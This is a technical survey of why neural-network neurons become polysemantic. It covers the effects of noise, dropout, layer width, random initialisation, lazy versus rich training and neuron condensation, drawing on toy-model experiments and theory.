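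Noise can also make it better for features to share a neuron. Under the L1 penalty, the loss is the same whether dog and aeroplane share a neuron or have one each. Under two-valued noise with σ below 1, the loss is higher with separate neurons. When the input is a dog, the noise on the aeroplane neuron is positive half the time and produces a false "aeroplane", with an average squared error of σ²/2. If the two features share a neuron with weights of 1 and −1, the aeroplane output receives −1 ± σ, which is always negative, so the ReLU turns it into zero and removes this error.

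The features won't necessarily all pair up. With 256 features and σ = 0.1, pairing lowers the loss by 0.005 per input, while tilting every encoding slightly away from all the others lowers it by about 0.1. Tilting gives each neuron one large weight and many tiny negative ones. Training could still settle on pairs that formed by chance early on, but the loss alone doesn't make pairing the best solution.

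### Gaussian noise that passes through a ReLU

Bricken and colleagues wanted to explain why so few neurons in the brain, an estimated 15%, are active at once. Their main network, an autoencoder with a ReLU hidden layer, receives a noisy image and learns to output the clean one. Each input value gets its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A hidden neuron with incoming weights **w**ⱼ sums this noise with the signal, so its total varies around the noise-free value with a standard deviation of σ‖**w**ⱼ‖.

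In a linear hidden layer, this noise would give the neuron axes no special role. The ReLU, however, cuts the noise off separately on each neuron, and the effect depends on how far the neuron's noise-free total is from zero. Taking the standard deviation of the noise at the neuron as the unit, a truncated Gaussian gives these values:

| Noise-free total | Average shift in the neuron's output | Average squared disturbance |
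| --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

Let ηⱼ be the change that noise makes to the output of neuron *j*, *d*ⱼ the weight from that neuron to one output unit, and *r* the error of that unit without noise. Averaged over the noise, its squared error is

*r*² − 2*r* Σⱼ *d*ⱼE[ηⱼ] + Σⱼ *d*ⱼ²E[ηⱼ²] + Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ *d*ⱼ*d*ₖE[ηⱼηₖ]

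Everything after *r*² comes from the noise, and Bricken and colleagues read the three sums as implicit loss terms.

The sum with E[ηⱼ] concerns the activation margin. When a neuron is near its threshold, the ReLU passes on noise that raises its input but removes part of the noise that lowers it, so the neuron's average output rises. This increase is largest at the threshold and nearly zero two standard deviations away on either side. It is therefore best for a neuron to be clearly off or clearly on. Larger incoming weights don't help, because they magnify the noise as much as the signal.

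The sum containing E[ηⱼ²] favours sparsity. A neuron that is firmly off blocks almost all the noise, while one that is firmly on passes almost all of it to the output. Each active neuron therefore adds error, which it must offset by improving the reconstruction. The paper's appendix overstates the disturbance for inactive neurons because its formula doesn't subtract the part of the noise needed to reach the threshold. With the correct values, the advantage of being off is even larger.

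The last sum involves pairs of neurons. All hidden neurons receive the same noisy image, so two neurons with similar incoming weights make similar errors, which can add up at the output. If their weights pick out different parts of the image, both neurons can remain useful with less of this shared error. Bricken and colleagues call this specialisation.

Earlier mathematical treatments assumed very small noise and derived a single penalty on the output's sensitivity to the input. Training with that penalty instead of actual noise produced neither sparse activity nor specialised weights. The small-noise approximation leaves out the truncation, so this result is fairly good evidence that the truncation matters.

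### What happened on photographs

The experiments mostly used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs that includes 50,000 for training. The autoencoder had 10,000 hidden neurons and received either a photograph's 3,072 pixel values or 256 numbers that another trained network had computed from the photograph. Bricken and colleagues trained it at a range of noise levels until the fraction of active neurons stopped changing.

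The more noise they added, the fewer neurons responded to each input. The biases (the constants added before the ReLU) started at zero and became negative, so neurons were off by default. In the runs on the 256-number inputs, all the neurons converged to roughly the same bias, and their incoming weight vectors to roughly the same length. Replacing the 10,000 separate biases with one shared number barely changed performance or sparsity. No neurons were permanently inactive at this stage, but many became so when training with the Adam optimiser continued long after the sparse solution appeared.

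With raw pixels as input, the noise also changed the neurons' receptive fields, which are their incoming weights viewed as images. At moderate noise levels, most clearly from about σ = 0.3, many neurons acquired weights resembling Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a particular place and angle. Others had a centre-surround pattern, which contrasts a small spot with the ring around it. Both patterns occur in animal visual systems. The team acknowledged that they made the comparison by eye.

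The noise produced nearly the same sparsity in each run. When Bricken and colleagues averaged the fraction of active neurons over three seeds, the error bars were too small to see. With strong noise, networks with smaller starting weights became sparse sooner, because training had to shrink the incoming weights before the negative biases could switch many neurons off.

Training settings could also prevent activity from becoming sparse. On the 256-number inputs, plain gradient descent with a low learning rate and large batches ended with about half the neurons active and the biases barely changed. But on raw pixels, every optimiser the team tried led to sparse activity.

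In one set of runs, the team gradually reduced the noise to zero between passes 800 and 1,600 through the data, and the networks remained sparse. On a version of the task with ten image classes, a baseline network had 66% of its neurons active and an accuracy of 93.4%. Networks trained with noise of 0.1 and 0.3 ended with 55% and 45% of their neurons active, respectively, and both reached 94.3% accuracy.

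Results in deeper networks were mixed. In small language models based on GPT-2, the team added noise before each block of neurons and later removed it. At σ = 3, the fractions of neurons active in the three blocks were 6%, 2% and 13%, compared with 17%, 18% and 30% without noise, and prediction didn't get significantly worse. In AlexNet, an image classifier with convolutional layers, accuracy on new images stayed around 62% after the noise was removed, compared with 82% for the baseline. Most of the apparent sparsity there came from neurons that never fired.

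These measurements don't show how many features a neuron represents. A neuron that fires on only 2% of inputs is sparse even if half of those inputs contain cats and the other half cars. Bricken and colleagues tried to quantify specialisation, but standard measures such as the cosine similarity between weight vectors failed to capture the difference they could see. Edge detectors do appear to respond to one feature each. For the neurons in the language models, the published evidence is the activity level, which is weak evidence about polysemanticity.

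### Why dropout spreads features out

Dropout affects a neuron in proportion to its output. Deleting a large output does a lot of damage, while deleting a zero does none. Training programs usually scale up the surviving outputs to keep the average unchanged. In the tied-weight autoencoder without a penalty, deletion with probability *p* then gives the output for a feature that is present a variance of

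(*p*/(1 − *p*)) Σₖ *w*ₖ⁴

This is the same sum of fourth powers that two-valued noise tends to increase, but here a large value raises the loss. With *p* = ½, a feature that has a single weight of 1 comes out as either 0 or 2, so its variance is 1. If 100 neurons share the weight equally, the variance falls to 0.01.

A feature can be spread over several neurons without being mixed with others. In a layer of 1,024 neurons, each of 256 features could have four neurons to itself, which would reduce the average squared error from dropout to 0.25. A better layout has every feature use all 1,024 neurons, with weights of +1/32 or −1/32 in sign patterns that keep the encodings at right angles. The error on the feature that is present is then about 0.001. Dropout also disrupts the cancellation between different patterns, which adds some noise to the other 255 outputs, but the output ReLU halves the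 average square of that noise. The total error is about 0.125, half that of the layout with dedicated neurons.

Dropout thus favours mixed neurons in this network even when there are four neurons per feature. It also reduces the effect of random initialisation, because the best layout puts every feature on every neuron and the starting weights can influence only the signs.

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, reach a similar conclusion by treating a network as a noisy communication channel. If each layer deletes a fraction *D* of its neurons and the network has no redundancy, the information that gets through *N* layers is roughly *C*(1 − *D*)ᴺ, where *C* is the capacity without noise. A network that encodes its information redundantly and repairs the damage at each layer can carry about *C*(1 − *D*) through all *N* layers.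 With 20% dropout and ten layers, the network keeps about 80% of its original capacity with redundancy and repair, compared with 11% without redundancy.

The simplest redundant code is repetition. Using three dedicated neurons per feature would reduce the chance of losing a feature in a layer with 20% dropout to 0.8%, but would take three times as many neurons. Efficient codes make each transmitted symbol depend on several parts of the message, so that what is lost can be recovered from the symbols that survive. In a network, the equivalent is neurons that each carry parts of several features. Marshall and Kirchner therefore expect noise to discourage monosemantic codes, though they leave open whether a redundant code might make a layer easier to interpret as a whole.

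They tested for redundancy in two ways. First, they trained a very deep network to preserve its input under dropout and estimated how much information about the input each layer retained. The network avoided the exponential loss of information. Second, they trained image autoencoders with different dropout rates and measured how the variance of the hidden activations was distributed over perpendicular directions. When a few directions hold most of the variance, the activations are redundant. With higher dropout, the variances generally fell more steeply from largest to smallest, and the later layers showed step-like patterns of the kind that error-correcting codes produce.

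These experiments support the claim that dropout makes networks redundant, but they are much weaker evidence that it makes neurons polysemantic. The variances along perpendicular directions don't change when the axes are rotated, so four identical neurons dedicated to dogs could produce the same result as four neurons that each mix dogs with something else. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) extends the redundancy account to large language models, but it relies on Marshall and Kirchner for the link between redundancy and mixed neurons.

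*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) measured how many features fit into small networks trained with dropout. The networks had 16 to 128 hidden neurons, and each had to solve three tasks that depended on whether the number of ones among four particular input bits was odd or even. The team trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden activations, calculated each dictionary entry's share *p*ᵢ of the total activation, and converted the shares into a number of effective features, *F* = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ). Ten equally active entries give *F* = 10, and *F* is lower if a few entries dominate.

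As the dropout rate rose from zero to 90%, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to half. The narrowest networks lost the most. The proposed explanation is that each feature takes up more neurons, which leaves room for fewer features. If so, dropout can increase polysemanticity while reducing superposition. The common practice of treating a mixed neuron as a sign of superposition would then be especially misleading in networks that use dropout.

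Bereska and colleagues call this finding preliminary. The networks also became less accurate as dropout increased, so some features may have disappeared only because the networks had stopped solving part of the problem. The measurement also applies to whole layers rather than individual neurons, so it can show that a layer holds fewer effective features but not that more neurons carry each one.

### Whether noise is a cause or a remedy

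The two proposals conflict partly because they define changes in polysemanticity differently. Two-valued noise on hidden neurons and Gaussian noise before a ReLU can both concentrate a feature on fewer neurons. Like the L1 penalty, such noise can make most neurons more monosemantic but still leave two unrelated features sharing a neuron where both had an early lead by chance.

The hidden nonlinearity accounts for another part. Pairing features with opposite signs works only in a linear hidden layer, so noise can't make it worthwhile in the network of Bricken and colleagues. They also found that GELU and ELU, which like the ReLU are nearly flat on one side, generally produced sparsity too. The symmetric sigmoid and tanh did not, presumably because they are flat at both ends, so noise also has little effect on a neuron that is strongly on.

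The kurtosis of the noise probably explains less of the difference. Bricken and colleagues obtained similar sparsity with Gaussian noise and with Laplace noise, which has heavier tails. But this isn't a clean test of the kurtosis argument, because each hidden neuron adds up noise from hundreds or thousands of inputs. Unless a few of the weights are much larger than the rest, the sum is close to Gaussian whatever the original distribution. In the linear autoencoder, the noise is added directly to the neurons, so a feature that settles on one neuron receives noise with its original distribution.

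When Bricken and colleagues injected noise deeper inside a three-layer network, training made the weights and biases before it very large, so the signal dwarfed the noise and the noise lost most of its effect. This can't happen in the tied-weight autoencoder, because longer encodings would make its outputs too large. In an ordinary network, added activation noise may therefore do little unless something limits the size of the activations. Dropout is harder to counter this way, because deleting an output removes all of it, however large it is.

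The remaining difference is that Lecomte's inputs contain one feature each, whereas photographs contain many edges and textures at once. A network that has to reconstruct all of them makes larger errors if it confuses any two. This could keep features apart with or without noise, and neither set of experiments separates the effect of noise from the effect of features occurring together. Separating them would require a ReLU network with known features, in which the experimenter varies how often features occur together, adds the noise at the input or at the hidden neurons, and counts the features on each neuron at the end. Each setting would also need several seeds. Bricken and colleagues' three seeds gave similar numbers of active neurons, but the features could still have been grouped differently in every run.

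## Experiments with known features: what limited width decides and what chance decides

Experimenters who generate the training data know every feature, so they can read from the weights which neurons carry each one. Lecomte's autoencoder was one such experiment, with more than enough neurons to give each feature its own. Most others give the network fewer neurons or dimensions than features, so some features have to share or be left out. The width of the layer and the statistics of the data largely determine how much sharing there is, but which features share often depends on chance.

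### Which features get a dimension of their own

The simplest model of Elhage and colleagues is an autoencoder that compresses its features into a smaller linear layer and reconstructs them as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*). Each feature is present with probability *p* and, when present, takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss weights each feature's error by its importance.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can use the dimension for one feature and always output the other's average value, or it can store both with weights of 1 and −1. Suppose each feature is present with probability *p*, the first has importance 1, and the second has importance *I*, which is at most 1. Dropping the second feature gives a loss of *I*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4). Sharing gives a loss of (1 + *I*)*p*²/6, because errors occur only when both features are present. If the features are equally important,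 sharing is better when each is present in less than 57% of inputs. If the second is only a tenth as important, this threshold falls to 16%.

Other layouts are possible. Shi and colleagues describe an exact calculation by Tom McGrath for the same network without the constant *b*. When both features are common and important, the best weights can both be about 0.71, so the network stores a blend of two unrelated features.

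Scherlis and colleagues generalised this trade-off by treating dimensions as a budget. If **w**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, its capacity is

*C*ᵢ = (**w**ᵢ · **w**ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ)²

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and each feature in a pair pointing in opposite directions has ½. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. At the optimum, a little extra capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would still reduce the loss by more than this amount when the feature already has nearly a full dimension. It gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less.

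They solved this exactly for a network that predicts a weighted sum of squared features. One of their cases has six features and three neurons, and only one feature differs in importance from the rest. For features that follow a bell curve around zero when present, their formulas give these limits:

| How often each feature is present | Dropped if its relative importance is below | Gets a full dimension if its relative importance is above |
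| --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 1.56 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 2.27 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 2.48 |

In this model, features that are always present never need to share a neuron, while rare ones share over a wide range of importance. The formulas use the features' kurtosis, which rises as the features become rarer.

However, the capacities don't determine which neurons respond to a feature. This network's output depends only on the sum of the squared neuron values, so rotating the hidden layer doesn't change the output. Scherlis and colleagues also note that many different weight tables have the same capacities.

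To study individual neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their autoencoder and trained it with five neurons on ten features of decreasing importance. When features were present in at least half of the inputs, every neuron carried one feature. When they were present in about 20% to 50% of inputs, the three most important features kept their own neurons and the next three shared the other two. At 4% of inputs or less, each feature used a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if each feature has a different pair, every neuron responds to four features.

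The published layouts are the best of 1,000 runs at each level of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues say that typical runs were often similar, but choosing the best run removes most of the variation that different seeds might cause. The layouts therefore show which arrangements limited width favours, but not how reliably a single run produces them.

### Why equal features get random partners

Suppose all features are equally common, equally important and independent, and in one run the model stores "dog" opposite "aeroplane". Swapping the starting weights of "aeroplane" and "violin", and the training examples they appear in, would make the model store "dog" opposite "violin" instead. The swapped weights and examples were just as likely as the originals, so across seeds "dog" is equally likely to be paired with any other feature.

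Partners can therefore vary greatly from one run to the next. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equal features and 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, features settled in opposite pairs, two to a dimension, so only about 60 of the 400 fit. By the symmetry argument, a second run would keep only about nine of the same 60 features on average, and the chance that even one of the 30 pairs reappeared would be roughly 1%. The number of shared dimensions would be nearly the same in both runs.

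Correlations in the data leave less to chance. Elhage and colleagues trained several networks with four features in two dimensions. If the features were independent and stored as opposite pairs, there would be three equally likely ways to pair them. When the data contained two sets of two features that never occurred together, the members of each set ended up opposite each other, which leaves only one pairing. When the members of each set always occurred together, they ended up at right angles, so each feature's opposite had to come from the other set. That leaves two pairings, and the random seed determines which one occurs.

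Elhage and colleagues point out that if features were grouped in neurons entirely at random, one could find polysemantic neurons by comparing networks. They didn't expect it to be that simple, because correlations between features strongly influence which ones share a neuron. Two unrelated features could share a neuron in every run because they rarely occur together.

Newer experiments extend this to neurons that must compute something. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which a network with 50 ReLU neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. When trained on squared error, the network computed half of the features and dropped the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more, it handled all of them about equally well. In the second case, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The spread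 of errors across features hardly changed over ten seeds.

*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) compares this layout to a code that assigns each feature a random set of neurons. However, the features are spread more evenly across neurons than chance alone would produce. If each feature's neurons were drawn independently, many neurons would have fewer than eight features or more than 14, so training seems to balance the numbers. Which features share a neuron may still be close to random. If every feature used six randomly chosen neurons, about 56% of feature pairs would share at least one. The reported seed comparison covers the errors but not the pairs, so the randomness of the pairing is inferred from the symmetry of the task.

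### When the start affects how many features fit

Width strictly fixes the amount of sharing only if training finds the best layout. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent has trouble moving from one geometric layout to another. With five features in two dimensions, they had to fit each model several times to get clean results, because some runs stopped at a pentagon when two opposite pairs would have been better, or the reverse.

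In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied such arrangements with six features in two dimensions and one feature per input. They proved that several regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. In a pentagon, the network represents five features and drops the sixth. The loss is 0.0687, or 0.0618 if the network outputs the dropped feature's average value instead of zero. A hexagon represents all six features and has a loss of 0.0482.

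In one set of experiments, Chen and colleagues started training from a square with a little random noise added to the weights. In another, they started 400 runs from varied weights, sampled from those that fitted a small dataset reasonably well. Runs paused at the losses of known polygons and their variants, then sometimes dropped suddenly to a lower loss. They never saw a run go from a pentagon to a hexagon, although they thought it might happen very rarely. A run that reaches a pentagon is therefore likely to leave out a feature that would have fitted. The loss is the same whichever feature is left out, so the starting weights and the random batches determine which one it is.

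These starting points were special, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary random weights lead to each polygon. The starting weights also don't determine everything. In a larger model, Elhage and colleagues saw features jump between levels of capacity and swap places during training.

### Arithmetic networks that learn different features

The features in these autoencoders are entries in a list, whereas *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) examined networks that have to find useful features for themselves. In one task, the network receives two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects and must output the result of doing one after the other. It can solve this with a mathematical representation, which assigns each reordering a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. Several representations work, and a network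 may learn any selection of them.

In the network examined most closely, 119 of the 128 hidden neurons used one four-dimensional representation, called the standard representation. Seven used the sign representation, which records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and two were always off. No neuron combined the two representations.

Across 50 seeds, the networks used the same general method but learned different sets of representations. Most learned two, usually sign and standard, and some learned more. Two five-dimensional representations and a second four-dimensional one were less common, and a six-dimensional one never appeared. The seed affected which representations a network learned, but some were easier or more useful to learn than others.

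In clock arithmetic, where the task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number such as 113, the network's options are exactly equal. The network places the numbers around a circle and turns addition into rotation. For 113, it can use circles of 56 different frequencies, which differ in how far apart consecutive numbers sit. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns any frequency into any other without changing the task. Chughtai and colleagues found 14 frequencies across four runs, counting repeats. Frequency 56 occurred in two runs and the other 12 in one run each. Random selection would produce about 1.3 such repeats on average.

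Chughtai and colleagues suggested that the starting weights might predict the choice. Ding, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024), using networks where usually only three to five frequencies survived training. They fixed the starting embedding, the table of numbers that represents each input, and repeated training with new starting weights elsewhere and new training data. Over ten embeddings with 50 runs each, a frequency's strength in the starting embedding had a correlation of 0.85 with how often that frequency survived.

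They also changed the strength of one frequency before training. It survived in nearly every run when they made it much stronger than the rest, but rarely when they made it much weaker. This is better evidence than the correlation, since nothing else about the embedding changed. But the starting embedding doesn't fully determine which frequencies survive. When they reduced all but two frequencies to almost nothing, training sometimes revived one of the weakened ones.

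Ding and colleagues also report that a simple classifier separated surviving frequencies from the rest with 83.8% accuracy, using each frequency's initial strength and rate of change. Some of their experiments used the numbers 0 to 58, which give 29 frequencies. If three to five of these survive, predicting that none will is right 83% to 90% of the time. Unless the team balanced the two groups, the classifier's accuracy is therefore little evidence that these initial values predict which frequencies survive.

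As with the autoencoders, the network's size influenced how many features it kept, and more frequencies survived when the embedding had more dimensions. The network needed at least three frequencies to bring the loss close to zero, so any beyond three were partly redundant.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, asked this question about single neurons rather than the whole network. They trained 512 ReLU neurons on clock arithmetic with 23 numbers, which allows 11 frequencies. Each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights start with a random amount of every frequency, but after training they contain only one. For a simplified network with small starting weights, He and colleagues proved that the frequencies in a neuron compete. Larger starting weights help a frequency win, as does a closer match between the phases (the positions of the wave's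 peaks) in its incoming and outgoing weights, which makes it grow faster.

The frequency a neuron learns therefore depends on chance, but the trained network contained all 11. If each neuron's frequency were random, 512 neurons would almost certainly cover all of them. The networks of Ding and colleagues kept only a few frequencies, probably because all their neurons read from the same embedding, where the frequencies compete before they reach any neuron.

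Every neuron in He and colleagues' network ends up with only one frequency, though which one may differ between seeds. A neuron that changes from seed to seed is therefore not necessarily polysemantic.

### Starting with perpendicular features

If random starting weights cause unwanted sharing, more orderly ones might prevent some of it. A small study on a personal website tested this in a network with eight features and 12 hidden units. It compared ordinary random weights with orthogonal initialisation, which sets the starting directions at right angles. It also compared two-valued noise with heavy-tailed noise, and ran each combination with ten seeds.

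The study trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden layer and measured how much the directions in its dictionary overlapped, giving more weight to important features. With an L1 penalty and ReLU neurons, the average scores were:

| Starting weights | Noise | Overlap score | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Two-valued | 8.70 | – |
| Orthogonal | Two-valued | 8.11 | −6.8% |
| Random | Heavy-tailed | 9.11 | +4.7% |
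| Orthogonal | Heavy-tailed | 8.30 | −4.6% |

The scores of the first group had a standard deviation of 1.45. If the other groups varied as much, two averages of ten runs would typically differ by about 0.65 by chance. Orthogonal initialisation lowered the score by 0.59, and heavy-tailed noise raised it by 0.41, so neither effect is clear. The largest improvement, 26.8%, came from a combination that also replaced the L1 penalty with one on squared weights and the ReLU with GELU, so it is weak evidence about initialisation.

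The overlap score doesn't count features per neuron either, although the features were known. Two features can start at right angles and still share a neuron. For example, the directions (3, 2, 2) and (4, −3, −3) are perpendicular, but both are largest on the first neuron. The data also contained three groups of features that often occurred together, so some of the overlap may reflect real relations between them. A better test would use independent features and count how many share a neuron.

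### Networks whose features nobody knows

Nobody can list all the useful features in a language model or image classifier, so nobody can tell whether a layer has too few neurons for them. Elhage and colleagues argue that their toy models resemble real networks because both contain a mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. This supports their account but doesn't rule out chance, since Lecomte's model produces the same mixture even with more neurons than features.

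The argument for random partners is also harder to apply to real features. It requires features that could trade places without changing the loss, but real features differ in how common they are, how much they matter and which other features they occur with. Large differences may determine the partners in every run, though the seed could still determine which partner a feature gets when several are almost equally good. The toy experiments can't show how common such near-ties are in real data, because the experimenters chose how similar to make the features.

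## Theory: when training keeps or erases its starting weights

A "dog" feature could share a neuron almost equally well with any of several other features. In that case, the seed can determine which one it shares with only if the effect of the starting weights lasts until training ends, which depends mainly on how large those weights are and how noisy the updates are.

### Networks that barely move

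A two-layer ReLU network with *m* neurons and one output computes Σⱼ *a*ⱼ ReLU(**w**ⱼ · **x**), where **w**ⱼ holds the incoming weights of neuron *j* and *a*ⱼ is its outgoing weight. Suppose all the weights start at a typical size *s* and training has to change the output by about 1. If every outgoing weight changes by δ in a helpful direction, the output changes by roughly *m*δ*s*, so δ has to be about 1/(*ms*). As a fraction of the starting weight, this is 1/(*ms*²). With 10,000 neurons, the rough figures are:

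| Typical starting weight | Change needed, relative to starting weight |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 100 |

When the weights start large, tiny adjustments spread over many neurons are enough to fit the data. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls this lazy training. The network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights throughout training, and each neuron keeps almost the same random direction. When the weights start small, they have to move far, and the data determine the neurons' directions. This is called the rich regime, or feature learning.

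Chizat and colleagues compared the two regimes on data generated by a network with three neurons. The trained neurons moved to match the directions of those three neurons when the starting weights were small, but stayed close to where they began when the starting weights were large. Both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but in a version with 100 inputs, the error on new data grew with the scale of the starting weights. Convolutional image classifiers also did worse when trained in the lazy regime, so lazy training is unlikely to explain why such networks work well.

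*An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) gives the boundary between the regimes for infinitely wide two-layer networks. If the weights in both layers start at a typical size of *m*⁻ᵍ, the relative movement of the incoming weights tends to zero when *g* is below ½ and grows without limit when *g* is above ½. The rough calculation gives the same boundary, because *ms*² equals 1 when *s* is 1/√*m*. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey of the field, lists the contrast between lazy and rich learning among the limits that make training easier to analyse.

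A ReLU neuron with random incoming weights responds to about half of all features, in random proportions, and lazy training preserves this mixture. Nearly every neuron is therefore polysemantic, however wide the layer is, and a new seed produces entirely different mixtures. Lecomte's collisions, by contrast, happen deep in the rich regime, where training removes almost all of the initial mixing but a few pairs of features still share a neuron.

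### Small weights turn before they grow

When all the weights are very small, the network outputs almost zero for every input. Its errors therefore depend only on the labels, and each neuron moves almost independently of the others. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2023), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, analysed this phase for a classifier whose labels *y*ᵢ are +1 or −1. They define

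**s**ⱼ = Σ *y*ᵢ**x**ᵢ,

where the sum runs over the examples that activate neuron *j*. If *a*ⱼ is positive, the neuron turns towards **s**ⱼ, which means towards the positive examples that activate it and away from the negative ones. If *a*ⱼ is negative, it turns the other way. As it turns, different examples activate it, and **s**ⱼ changes too.

The theorem assumes that examples with the same label point in similar directions, that examples with different labels point away from each other, and that |*a*ⱼ| equals the length of **w**ⱼ at the start. A neuron with a positive outgoing weight that starts active on at least one positive example ends up active on all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The same holds for neurons with negative outgoing weights, with the labels swapped. A neuron that starts active on no examples whose label matches the sign of its outgoing weight may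 stop responding to any example. The time neurons take to turn doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, but smaller weights take longer to grow to a useful size. If the weights start small enough, the neurons finish turning before the loss has fallen much.

So the data determine the two directions, and chance determines which neurons learn each one. If the signs of the outgoing weights are random, typically 45 to 55 neurons in a layer of 100 will have a positive outgoing weight. Two runs then differ mostly in which neurons learn each direction and how many do. Chance can have a larger effect in a very narrow layer. With four neurons, the probability that all the outgoing weights have the same sign is one in eight, and when they do, one of the directions is left without a neuron.

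*Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) extended the analysis to much more general data. In their account, the data assign a value to every possible direction of a neuron. Neurons with positive outgoing weights move toward a nearby maximum of this value and those with negative ones toward a nearby minimum, so a neuron's starting direction determines which one it reaches. There are usually few of these maxima and minima. Earlier studies that followed training from start to finish on particular datasets found one or two such directions, and one study found four.

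Nobody has a general rule for how many directions a dataset produces. The main theorem also assumes that the landscape has no saddle points, where a neuron could stay for an arbitrarily long time. Early alignment occurs in experiments with deeper networks, but *Compressive Sensing* (2026), an introduction to that field and its links with deep learning, describes extending the theory to ReLU networks with more than two layers as a largely open problem.

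### Many neurons in few directions

All the neurons in a layer follow the same equation of motion and differ only in where they start. If that equation has fewer stable endpoints than there are neurons, many of them have to end up in the same place. Xu and colleagues call this clustering of similar neurons "condensation".

In one experiment, 100 ReLU neurons with starting weights of about 0.0001 learned a curve built from four ReLU functions. The neurons soon gathered in a few directions, and the number of directions increased as training continued. The overview also reports clear clusters in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, but much less clustering in the first layer.

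A condensed layer has less room for features than its width suggests, since a hundred ReLU neurons that all point in one of two directions can do no more than two neurons could. Features may then have to share a direction even when the layer seems to have enough neurons for all of them.

Boursier and Flammarion prove that this can even stop a network from fitting three data points. In their example, the inputs are −0.9, 0 and 0.9, and the correct outputs are 1.1, 0.1 and 1.1. These points form a V, which two neurons could fit exactly, one for each side. But if the starting weights are small enough, all the active neurons with positive outgoing weights come to point in the same direction and stay aligned. The network ends up predicting about 0.77 for every input, even with infinitely many neurons.

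Each of these neurons responds to both sides of the V, so the layer merges two things that separate neurons could represent. A new seed wouldn't change this, because the data pull the neurons together. The fact that features share a neuron in a wide layer therefore doesn't show that chance caused it.

Xu and colleagues also report that dropout produces condensation at ordinary starting scales, so some of the redundancy that dropout creates may be near-copies of the same neuron rather than mixtures of features.

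### A difference that never fades

The smallest model with an incoming and an outgoing weight is *f* = *uv*. Let *g* be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product *uv*. Under gradient flow, which is noiseless training in infinitely small steps,

d*u*/d*t* = −*gv* and d*v*/d*t* = −*gu*.

Both *u*² and *v*² then change at the rate −2*guv*, so *u*² − *v*² never changes. Here are three starting points with a product of 2, trained until the product is 1:

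| Start (*u*, *v*) | *u*² − *v*² | End (*u*, *v*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 1 | 3 | 1.82, 0.55 |
| 1.41, 1.41 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 2 | −3 | 0.55, 1.82 |

All three compute the same function at the start and again at the end, but the difference between their weights lasts for ever.

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to explain why some networks keep a trace of the scale of their starting weights. Weight decay, which pulls each weight towards zero at a rate λ times its size, removes the trace by shrinking the difference *u*² − *v*² as e^(−2λ*t*). With λ = 0.01 and starting weights *u* = 2 and *v* = 1, the difference falls from 3 to about 0.41 by *t* = 100 and to 0.05 by *t* = 200.

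Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, change *u*² − *v*² even without weight decay. Suppose this makes *u* and *v* move at the same speed. Starting from 2 and 1, they would end at 1.62 and 0.62, and *u*² − *v*² would fall from 3 to 2.24. But *u* − *v* would stay at 1, so the final weights would still depend partly on the starting weights.

In a two-layer ReLU network, gradient flow preserves *a*ⱼ² − ‖**w**ⱼ‖² for every neuron, where *a*ⱼ is the neuron's outgoing weight and **w**ⱼ is the vector of its incoming weights. If this quantity starts above zero, *a*ⱼ can never reach zero, so it keeps its random initial sign. That sign permanently limits which directions the neuron can take.

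The size of the imbalance matters less for what the neuron represents. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one changes the imbalance, but the neuron still responds to the same inputs in the same proportions.

### How gradient noise wears the difference down

In practice, training takes steps of finite size. With learning rate η, one step changes *u* to *u* − η*gv* and *v* to *v* − η*gu*. The new difference between the squares is

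(1 − η²*g*²)(*u*² − *v*²).

As long as η*g* is small, every step reduces the difference, whether *g* is positive or negative. If each update uses the full dataset, *g* goes to zero as the model reaches its best fit, so the difference stops shrinking. If each update uses a small batch, *g* keeps fluctuating around zero. The average of *g*² is then *C*/*B*, where *C* is the variance of *g* across examples and *B* is the batch size, so the difference keeps shrinking by a fraction η²*C*/*B* per step.

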